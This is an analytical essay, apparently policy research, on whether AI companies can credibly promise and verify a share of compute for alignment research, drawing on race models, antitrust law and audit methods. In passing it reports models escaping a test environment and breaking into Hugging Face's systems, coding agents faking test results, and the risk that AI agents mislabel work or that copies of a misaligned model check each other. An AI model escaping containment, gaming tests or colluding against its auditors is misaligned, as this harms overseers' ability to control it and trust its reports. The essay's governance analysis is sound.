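The promise would fail even if automation helped both kinds of research equally. If it multiplies V and B by the same number m, the company keeps the reserve only while m is below P ÷ (V − B), with V and B at their original values. In this example, that limit is about 1.7. If m keeps growing, any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small. A penalty that grew with the value of the compute would work better. A penalty of a little over 30% of whatever the compute could earn would be enough at every value of m. If safety research gained only as much as in the example above, the penalty would have to be a little over 53%.

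Automation is advancing fast enough for this to matter soon. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday in early September 2026 and 5.7 by November. These figures measure the amount of work the agents do, not its value, but they show how quickly a company's reasons for wanting more research compute can change.

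The reputational penalty for breaking a promise has no comparable reason to grow. OpenAI lost several safety researchers around the time it dissolved the team, and it had to answer the senators. Two years later it was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Nobody knows what it would have been worth had it kept the promise, but any penalty was too small to stop its growth. The threat of resignations may also weaken during a crunch period, since a company needs its human researchers less when AI does most of the research. A serious accident could increase the penalty by making the public and the government much less forgiving.

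A company could also make its promise easier to keep by lowering V. *Windfall clauses* are promises to give away much of any enormous profit from AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies them in a model of a race. If the company in the example had to give away 40% of what the compute would earn in capability research, V would fall from $3.0 billion to $1.8 billion, below the $1.9 billion that P and B provide. But the company would then have two promises to keep, and the windfall promise would become costly when it won the race.

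### Two companies and a conditional promise

Suppose two companies have each promised a reserve, and both face the crunch-period figures. A company that moves its reserve to capability research gains $3.0 billion a quarter, of which $2.0 billion comes at its rival's expense. The lost safety research costs each company $1.4 billion, because a disaster would hurt both. The company that broke its promise also pays the $0.5 billion penalty. The table shows how each outcome compares with both companies keeping their promises, in billions of dollars a quarter, with the first company's result listed before its rival's.

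| | Rival keeps its reserve | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps its reserve** | 0, 0 | −3.4, +1.1 |
| **Company breaks its promise** | +1.1, −3.4 | −2.3, −2.3 |

The company is $1.1 billion better off if it breaks its promise, whatever the rival does. If both companies reason this way, each loses $2.3 billion.

Each company could instead promise to keep its reserve only as long as the other does. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends conditional promises for measures that would help if every frontier developer took them but would be burdensome and ineffective if only one did. It also recommends that the company explain what assurance it would need from the others.

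A conditional promise makes it less dangerous to be the cautious company. If the rival breaks its promise, the company can stop holding its own reserve without breaking its promise. It then pays no penalty and loses $1.8 billion a quarter, instead of the $3.4 billion it would lose by keeping the reserve. The prospect of this response also deters the rival, as long as enough time remains for the response to hurt it.

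Suppose the crunch period lasts six quarters and nobody pays a penalty until a breach is discovered. A hidden breach earns the cheating company $1.6 billion a quarter. Once the other company responds, the cheating company loses $2.3 billion each remaining quarter. A breach at the start therefore pays only if it stays hidden for more than about three and a half quarters. But a breach that would be discovered after one quarter still pays if it begins in roughly the last five months, because too little time remains for retaliation to cost more than the company gained.

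Each company will be tempted to break its promise near the end, and most of the danger in Gan's model comes in the final months. Each can also predict that the other will be tempted, which gives both a reason to break the promise first. They may keep their promises for longer if neither knows when the period will end.

Conditional promises can't help if both companies prefer an open race to mutual restraint, because a threat to race would then deter neither of them. For example, if the lost safety research cost each company only $0.4 billion per breach and there were no penalty, each would gain $0.2 billion a quarter by racing.

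### What the race models prove

In the table, a company gains the same amount by breaking its promise whatever its rival does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race in which one company's caution can make the others more cautious. Companies divide scarce resources between safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe, and speed, which raises their chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people).

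UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports the researchers' explanation that if one company can credibly commit to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and the result can be better for all of them. A company might therefore gain from promising a reserve even if nobody else does. But the researchers' model treats each company's division of resources as a single choice, so it shows what a credible promise could achieve but not whether a company would keep one after automation had made the compute more valuable.

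More competitors make the race worse in this model, because companies shift the same total resources toward speed. Beyond a critical number of competitors, companies race even though winning has a negative expected value, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe. Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but they can reduce the risk when there are few competitors and increase it when there are many. A government that paid for companies' safety compute could therefore do harm in a crowded market, if companies responded by moving their own resources to speed.

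Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closer to the question of whether restraint lasts, because their two companies can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profit before a disaster is

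profit = e^(αA − βA′)

where A is its own capability and A′ is its rival's. The number α (alpha) measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β (beta) how much it loses from its rival's.

Suppose the companies start out level, with capability no further along than safety. If the risk is the same whenever capability is ahead of safety, two thresholds for the hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, decide what they do:

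- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain restraint. Racing makes both of their profits grow faster, and the extra growth outweighs the risk.
- Between that threshold and (1 − g)α, restraint and racing can each sustain themselves. Both companies prefer restraint, but neither wants to slow down alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing cannot sustain itself, because a company would slow down for its own protection even against a rival that never did.

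This example uses invented values of 0.6 for α and 0.5 for β, with time measured in years. A year at top speed then raises a company's profit by 82% if its rival makes no progress, and a year of the rival's progress cuts the company's profit by 39%.

| Speed of safety progress (fraction of top speed) | Restraint fails if annual risk is below | Racing fails if annual risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 26% |
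| 0.9 | 1.0% | 5.8% |

A joint promise could do the most good between the two thresholds, because it could move both companies from racing to restraint without an outside penalty. Fudenberg and Koh prove that restraint can last in this range if each company responds to a breach by racing forever. Below the lower threshold, a promise would need an outside penalty.

The model does not include a compute reserve, because it assumes that no company can speed up safety by spending more on it. But faster safety progress lowers both thresholds, so a reserve that made alignment research much faster could help sustain a later agreement to slow down, in addition to what the research itself achieved. It would not guarantee an agreement, because when risk rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing remains possible however close safety progress comes to the companies' top speed.

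Other results are less encouraging for a promise made late or by a company with a lead. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. In the strategy that sustains restraint, the company behind keeps racing until it draws level, so the leader has to give up its lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that trailing companies will be the first to break their promises. People played a simplified AI race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They had no real company or catastrophe to worry about, but their behavior is what one would expect.

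Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a delay between a company's internal progress and the moment its rival can see it. With the numbers above (safety progress at half of top speed and future profits discounted at 15% a year), an annual risk of about 6% sustains restraint only if the delay is under five months. With an annual risk of just under 10%, the companies could tolerate a delay of about 22 months.

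These calculations assume that both companies agree on the risk, but real developers do not. If one puts the annual risk at 1% and its rival at 10%, the first may see no reason for the restraint that the second considers obviously worthwhile.

### Ways to bind a company

In the crunch-period example, V exceeds B by $1.6 billion a quarter, or $9.6 billion over 18 months. Any way of binding the company has to make breaking the promise cost at least that much.

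Precise public terms are the easiest to adopt. If OpenAI had promised 20 units of compute each year, the shortfall that Kahn's sources described would have been a clear breach within 12 months. Precise terms make a broken promise harder to deny, but the penalty is still limited to the value of the company's reputation, which in the example is less than a third of what is needed. Shareholders are unlikely to increase the penalty by suing, because a company would break this promise to earn more.

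A contract could set a penalty of the right size, but somebody has to want to enforce it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long included a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. According to Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the clause appeared to end in April 2026. Two companies can drop a term they no longer want, even if outsiders had relied on it. Outsiders also have trouble enforcing looser promises. Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused its leaders of betraying their shared vision for it. KTVU reports that a federal judge dismissed his claims in May 2026.

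A safety organization with its own reason to enforce the contract would be a better counterparty. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for a loss, and the loss from alignment research that never happened would be hard to price. The company could deposit the money with a third party beforehand so that nobody would have to collect it later, though it might still dispute the forfeiture in court. A deposit of $9.6 billion would be more than four fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Even with a deposit that large, a company would forfeit the money and take back its chips if it expected the compute to earn more than the example assumes.

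Handing the compute to an outside body makes a breach slower as well as more expensive. Suppose a company transfers its lease on a fifth of its chips to an independent research institute until the crunch period is over. To get them back, it would need the institute's consent or a court order, and a lawsuit might outlast the crunch period. The company could also offer to buy the chip time back. A poorly funded institute might accept, so the contract would have to forbid resale to developers.

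The institute would still depend on the company for access to its strongest unreleased models. Without that access, the institute would have plenty of chips but only weaker models to study or to use as researchers. Unless the contract also guaranteed access, the company could make the reserve much less useful without taking back any chips, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

A board or trust has control only if its directors can withstand a fight with management. OpenAI's board used its formal power to fire Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors who had removed him left. A chief executive who wanted to take compute from a reserve during a crunch period could expect similar support from employees whose shares would gain value. Anthropic's trust could also lose such a fight, if Mowshowitz reads the company's filing correctly.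 Management at either company might be able to break the promise and face only a few weeks of turmoil.

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as supposedly able to halt a model's release. Such a power could protect a reserve if the committee refused to approve new models until the company had used the promised compute for safety. A blocked release would hurt the company far more than embarrassment would. But the committee would have to be willing to block one, and the company's leaders would have a strong incentive to prefer directors who were unwilling to do so.

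If a company breaks a joint promise, its rivals impose the penalty. In the example, the company would lose $2.3 billion a quarter once the other responded, which is enough to deter a breach early in the crunch period but not near the end. Each additional company makes the promise harder to keep, because one breach can lead all the others to break it too. Chinese developers would probably not be part of it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, giving that as the reason for not slowing down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This objection applies less to a reserve taken from customer services, because capability research would continue at full speed.

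### Antitrust law

Joint promises raise an antitrust problem that a single company's promise does not. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly promise more compute for safety have agreed to sell less if they take compute that would have served customers, or to improve their products more slowly if they take it from capability research.

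Such an agreement may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said competition was making them cut safety research. They would have a stronger argument if they could show that the agreement gave customers something they valued, such as safer models, but no court has decided whether a joint compute reserve would count as such a benefit.

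Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. In a suit filed on September 18, 2026, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

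The suit is a particular problem for conditional promises. A company that announces it will reserve a fifth of its compute if its rivals do the same is openly inviting them to agree. If they then make matching announcements, a plaintiff can present these as an offer and an acceptance. An unconditional promise is much safer legally, but the company could fall behind if its rivals keep racing.

The terms of a joint promise can reduce the danger. Setting a minimum on compute for safety research looks less like a cartel than setting a maximum on compute for capability research, because each company can still buy more chips and use the rest of its compute to compete as hard as it likes. Reporting compute figures to an independent auditor would also be safer than sharing them with competitors, who could use them to predict each other's products.

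Government approval would help more, but how much depends on its form. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies what the government will not prosecute, but customers can still sue, and those who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Hammond suggested, would give companies some protection in court. Without such protection, companies could be penalized for keeping a joint promise.

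Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, which antitrust law exists to limit, can make a race safer in some circumstances. Fewer companies would also have fewer promises to coordinate. But merging frontier developers to protect a compute reserve would be a drastic remedy, and it would give the remaining companies more power over customers and governments.

### How OpenAI changed its rule on critical risks

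OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful comparison with the 20% pledge because the company rewrote it before having to apply its strictest part. The framework, first published in December 2023, sets out how OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. The original version required OpenAI to stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical", the top level, after safeguards.

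A revision in April 2025 replaced that rule with a requirement for safeguards. OpenAI could keep developing a model with critical capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm during development. OpenAI could also lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

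That made part of the commitment conditional on what rivals did, though none of them had promised anything in return. The condition protected OpenAI from falling behind but gave no one else a reason to be careful.

The framework still affected what OpenAI did. In summer 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Its models had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the response as stronger security, more monitoring and more alignment research. According to Constantin, OpenAI also paused some frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to pause.

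So OpenAI made a real sacrifice that at least one rival did not, though it apparently would not make one for the Superalignment team. The condition for keeping a promise may explain the difference. After the break-in, B was large because safeguards protected OpenAI itself from another damaging incident, and did so within weeks. The benefits of research on superintelligence alignment were years away and would mostly go to other people. The pause was also temporary, whereas the pledge would have taken chips from other teams for four years.

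A reserve might therefore hold up better if it were triggered by specific dangerous results in the company's own models, since the company would have its strongest reasons for caution when the reserve began. The promise would also need protection against being rewritten, because a company could weaken it shortly before the trigger, just as OpenAI could change its framework whenever it liked. One remedy is to require a year's notice before any weakening takes effect. In an 18-month crunch period, though, a company that gave notice on the first day could take the chips back for the last six months, when most of the danger comes.

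## Whether outsiders could check that a share is kept

In the example of two companies that had each promised a reserve, breaking the promise at the start of the crunch period benefited a company only if the breach stayed hidden for more than about three and a half quarters, so a check every few months could deter it. Outsiders would need to know how much compute the company used in total, how much went to safety research, and whether that research also made the company's models more capable.

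Outsiders can most easily establish a company's total compute, because somebody has to buy, house and power the chips. They would find it harder to see what the chips are computing. Even the company may not know how a piece of research affects capabilities until months later.

### Anthropic's week in July

The best disclosure so far is Anthropic's September 2026 breakdown, in which the company estimated that safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. IT之家 reports that safety's share was about 12% when Anthropic counted only the research and development done by AI. If the first total includes the work done by AI, that work used at most about half of the compute, because 12% of any larger amount would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall.

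The 12% figure is closer to what a reserve for AI-run research would measure, though it covers all safety research, not only alignment. The wording of a promise also matters. If a company had promised 10%, it could have cited the 12% figure to show that it was keeping its promise, and critics could have cited the other figure, from the same week, to show that it wasn't.

Anthropic labeled the work itself, on a best-effort basis. It calls its figures conservative because it did not count projects that advanced both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that projects with both benefits took another 10% of research compute. Anthropic's method would still give 6%, while a method that counted those projects as safety research would give 16% for the same work.

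A single week's figure is also little evidence that a company is keeping a promise that lasts for years. If safety teams used 18% of research compute one week in four and 2% in the other three, the average would be 6%, but the company could report three times that by choosing which week to measure. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its week this way, and 6% is not an impressive share. But no outsider has published a check of the labels or the total. Anthropic describes the measurements as a prototype and says that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification.

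Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI has disclosed how much compute its new monitoring adds and how much work its agents do, but outsiders can't tell from either number how much compute safety research gets.

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute without the company's help. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use, including chips rented from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the estimates cover research, training and inference together, so they don't show what share goes to safety.

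One way a company could cheat is by leaving some capability research out of its reported total, which makes safety's share look larger. If safety gets 6 of 100 units of compute and the company fails to report 25 units of capability research, the share looks like 8% instead of 6%. If it hides 50 units, the share looks like 12%. An independent estimate of the total would make the larger omission hard to keep up, but it might not be precise enough to catch the smaller one.

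### Projects that serve both purposes

Even honestly applied labels can fail to separate alignment research from product work. Training a coding agent to stop faking its test results, for example, is alignment research by almost any definition. But the trained agent also finishes more jobs properly, which is what customers pay for, so a product team might have ordered the same training run.

Compute can be correctly labeled as safety research when it is used, but the label can become misleading later. A safety team might build thousands of simulated office tasks to test whether agents misbehave when nobody is watching. Six months later, capability researchers could use the same tasks to train better agents. The company's original record would have been correct, but the reserved compute would also have contributed to a capability project.

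A whole method can move from alignment research into product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came largely out of alignment research and then became a standard step in building chatbots that people wanted to use.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that a company cannot get around by describing its work differently and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, and they would ignore activities that use little compute.

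If the definition proves hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest that one fix is to stop exempting narrow safety work and count it as capability research. A regulator could still enforce a cap on capability research under that rule, but it could not enforce a safety minimum, because there would be no separate category of safety work left to measure.

Strict counting also changes which research a company chooses. In the invented example, a company that had promised 20% would need another 14 percentage points of pure safety research under Anthropic's method, but only 4 more under the looser one. It could meet the strict target by dropping research on cheating by coding agents and funding experiments that nobody would use in a product. Some of those experiments might be valuable, but the strict method doesn't count research that improves the models people use, even though such research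 often helps the company for the same reason it helps safety.

### Making the company publish

The AI Futures Project's publication rule is meant to remove the need to judge the purpose of research. Auditors would mainly check that a company had published the results and code of everything it ran on its reserved share.

A company has less to gain from running a disguised capability project on reserved chips because it has to publish the results, which lets its rivals adopt the method too. Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race gives a rough idea of how much less. With the earlier values of 0.6 for the benefit of a company's own progress and 0.5 for the harm from its rival's, an advance equal to a year's work at top speed raises profit by 82% if the company keeps it private (e^0.6 = 1.82). If the rival gains just as much from it, profit rises by only 11% (e^0.1 = 1.11). The company would do better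 to run such projects on its other chips, where it can keep the results private.

The cost of the compute adds little to this deterrent, because under a mandatory minimum the company pays for the compute whatever it runs. Since it must use the reserve for something, it will compare the 11% with what it would gain from publishing safety research, and most of the benefit of that research goes to other people. The rule therefore makes cheating much less attractive but doesn't remove the temptation. With these values, the gain from cheating disappears only if rivals get 1.2 times as much out of the advance as the company does, which could happen if they had more chips to use it on.

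The rule would also need to require publication within weeks. With rivals only a few months apart, a company that could wait six months before publishing would keep most of the advantage of secrecy.

Publishing everything would also make the safety research worse. A company would keep its production code and newest algorithms out of any experiment whose code it had to release, so its safety team would study models unlike the ones it was about to deploy. The exception for code that reveals a model's architecture would limit this problem. The AI Futures Project would also let researchers withhold more in particular cases with permission from the auditors, who would see complete records of the work.

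Each appeal requires the judgment that the rule was meant to avoid, but only about the part the company wants to withhold, which is far less work than labeling every project. The exception for architecture is more worrying, because a better architecture is one of the most valuable capability advances a company could make. If auditors let the company hide the code, they would have to require a description detailed enough for rivals to copy the improvement.

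Publishing the research would also let other researchers judge its quality, which they could not do from compute records alone. They could see if a company had filled its reserve with dull experiments.

### Auditing the records

Larsen and Dean describe how an audit could work without full publication. The company would log each job's chip type, hours, code, data, and the person responsible. The log would also identify any AI agent that started a job. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Any job with some benefit to capability would count as capability research, even if it also improved safety.

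About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 of the projects it had not counted as capability research. It would choose these projects at random, giving those that used more compute a higher chance of selection. An independent auditor would check the report.

If disguised capability research made up a tenth of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Recognizing the disguise is harder. If readers recognized only one disguised project in ten, the chance of catching any would fall to 26% for one report. It would reach 84% after six reports if each disguise had an independent chance of failing, but a company could reuse a description that had worked.

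The audits would need only a small staff. If an auditor needed a day to investigate each sampled project, checking 30 projects every two weeks would take three full-time auditors per company.

Larsen and Dean think a determined company could get around their basic method. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to around 6% even against such a company. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, the error is too large for checking today's shares, since safety and other non-capability research takes only 4% of compute in their example company. The audit would work better if a company promised a large share, because one that reported 25% would still be giving at least 19%.

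A company could evade the audit by using chips that never appear in the log. Lifland regards this as a problem for almost any rule that limits what goes into AI research, because a company can do whatever the rule forbids on compute that nobody monitors. It might also have a partner do the capability research on the partner's own chips. Or it could report some of the chips it uses for capability research as idle. The example company reports 7% of its compute as idle, nearly twice what it reports for safety and other non-capability research.

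Larsen and Dean would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible into financial disclosures or reports with real legal liability. They expect chief executives and boards who could be liable for mistakes to check the figures much more carefully. Closer checks would help with errors the leaders didn't know about, including any that employees had introduced on purpose.

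### Employees and chip measurements

Employees often know why a manager ordered a project, and a log may not record the reason. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. It would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company.

Interviewing staff would be an easy check, but automation makes it less reliable. Any member of a 20-person team doing capability research under a safety label can report it, but when agents do the same work, perhaps only one or two people know what it is for. Agents could also mislabel work without anyone asking them to. If AI systems sort the logs, a misaligned model might be checking labels applied by its own copies.

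Measurements of the chips depend less on anyone's honesty. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Gan cites earlier research which found that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. With such tools, an auditor could catch a company that used its reserved chips to train its next frontier model.

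The same tools could not separate alignment experiments from small capability experiments, because training a small model to be more honest puts much the same load on a chip as training it to write better code. Measurement would therefore work best for a reserve with its own chips. An auditor could confirm that those chips were running and had never been used in a frontier training run, then check the logs to see whether the safety agents used the company's best model or an old one. A company that manages all its compute as one pool, as Anthropic does, would have to give up some flexibility to set chips aside this way.

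### Measuring the effect on capability

Even a perfect audit of labels and chips would not show how much the safety research had improved the company's models. In Gan's model, a regulator who had to choose a share early lost more from not knowing about this spillover than from any other kind of ignorance.

Companies have begun to publish one relevant measurement, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. OpenAI's Pachocki released his company's record of it in November 2026. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pachocki proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on loss, and cross them only once it was better at understanding and monitoring its models.

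A loss curve shows how fast a company's models improve, but not which research improved them. If loss fell faster after a company set up a reserve, the cause could be the safety research, more chips or better work by the capability teams. Kaplan also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. Much alignment research changes that later phase, so any capability gains it produces there would not appear in the curve.

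An auditor could test for spillover more directly by training two small models, one with a method developed on the reserved share and one without it, and comparing their abilities. This would take compute and could miss gains that appear only in large models. The auditor could also trace which of a finished frontier model's training methods were developed on the reserved share. That would give a more realistic answer, but only after the capability gain had happened. The AI Futures Project's alternative to publication, in which auditors estimate what a company could gain from its private safety research, would need this kind of evidence.

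### What METR's access produced

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best available guide to what outsiders can learn now. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data that the company supplied (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

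Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

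METR reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Its absence matters more than it would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

Even so, the access revealed uncertainty that Anthropic's public report had left out. In that report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup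 of 1.97. The public got a better account of how close the company was to its threshold because an outsider could read both versions and had the right to describe the difference.

Outside reviewers can also find weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

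METR went to Anthropic to assess how fast its models were improving, not to audit the 6% share of compute for safety. A similar team could probably confirm such a share in public, since Anthropic has already been willing to publish one. The project descriptions behind the number would be much more sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a safety project that had also advanced capability would fit that description well. A company would therefore have a respectable reason to withhold the evidence that would best expose misuse of a reserve. The publication rule would not allow this, because it relies on rivals benefiting from any capability research done on the reserved share.

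Access by invitation is also weak because the company can withdraw it, and it would have the most reason to do so in a quarter when it had moved the reserve to capability research. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor figures such as the safety share. Amodei's second essay, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, proposes employee-like access for evaluators as a principle of legislation. If a law also guaranteed them access to the compute logs, a company could no longer hide a broken promise by ending the arrangement, though the law would still have to specify how much the evaluators could publish.
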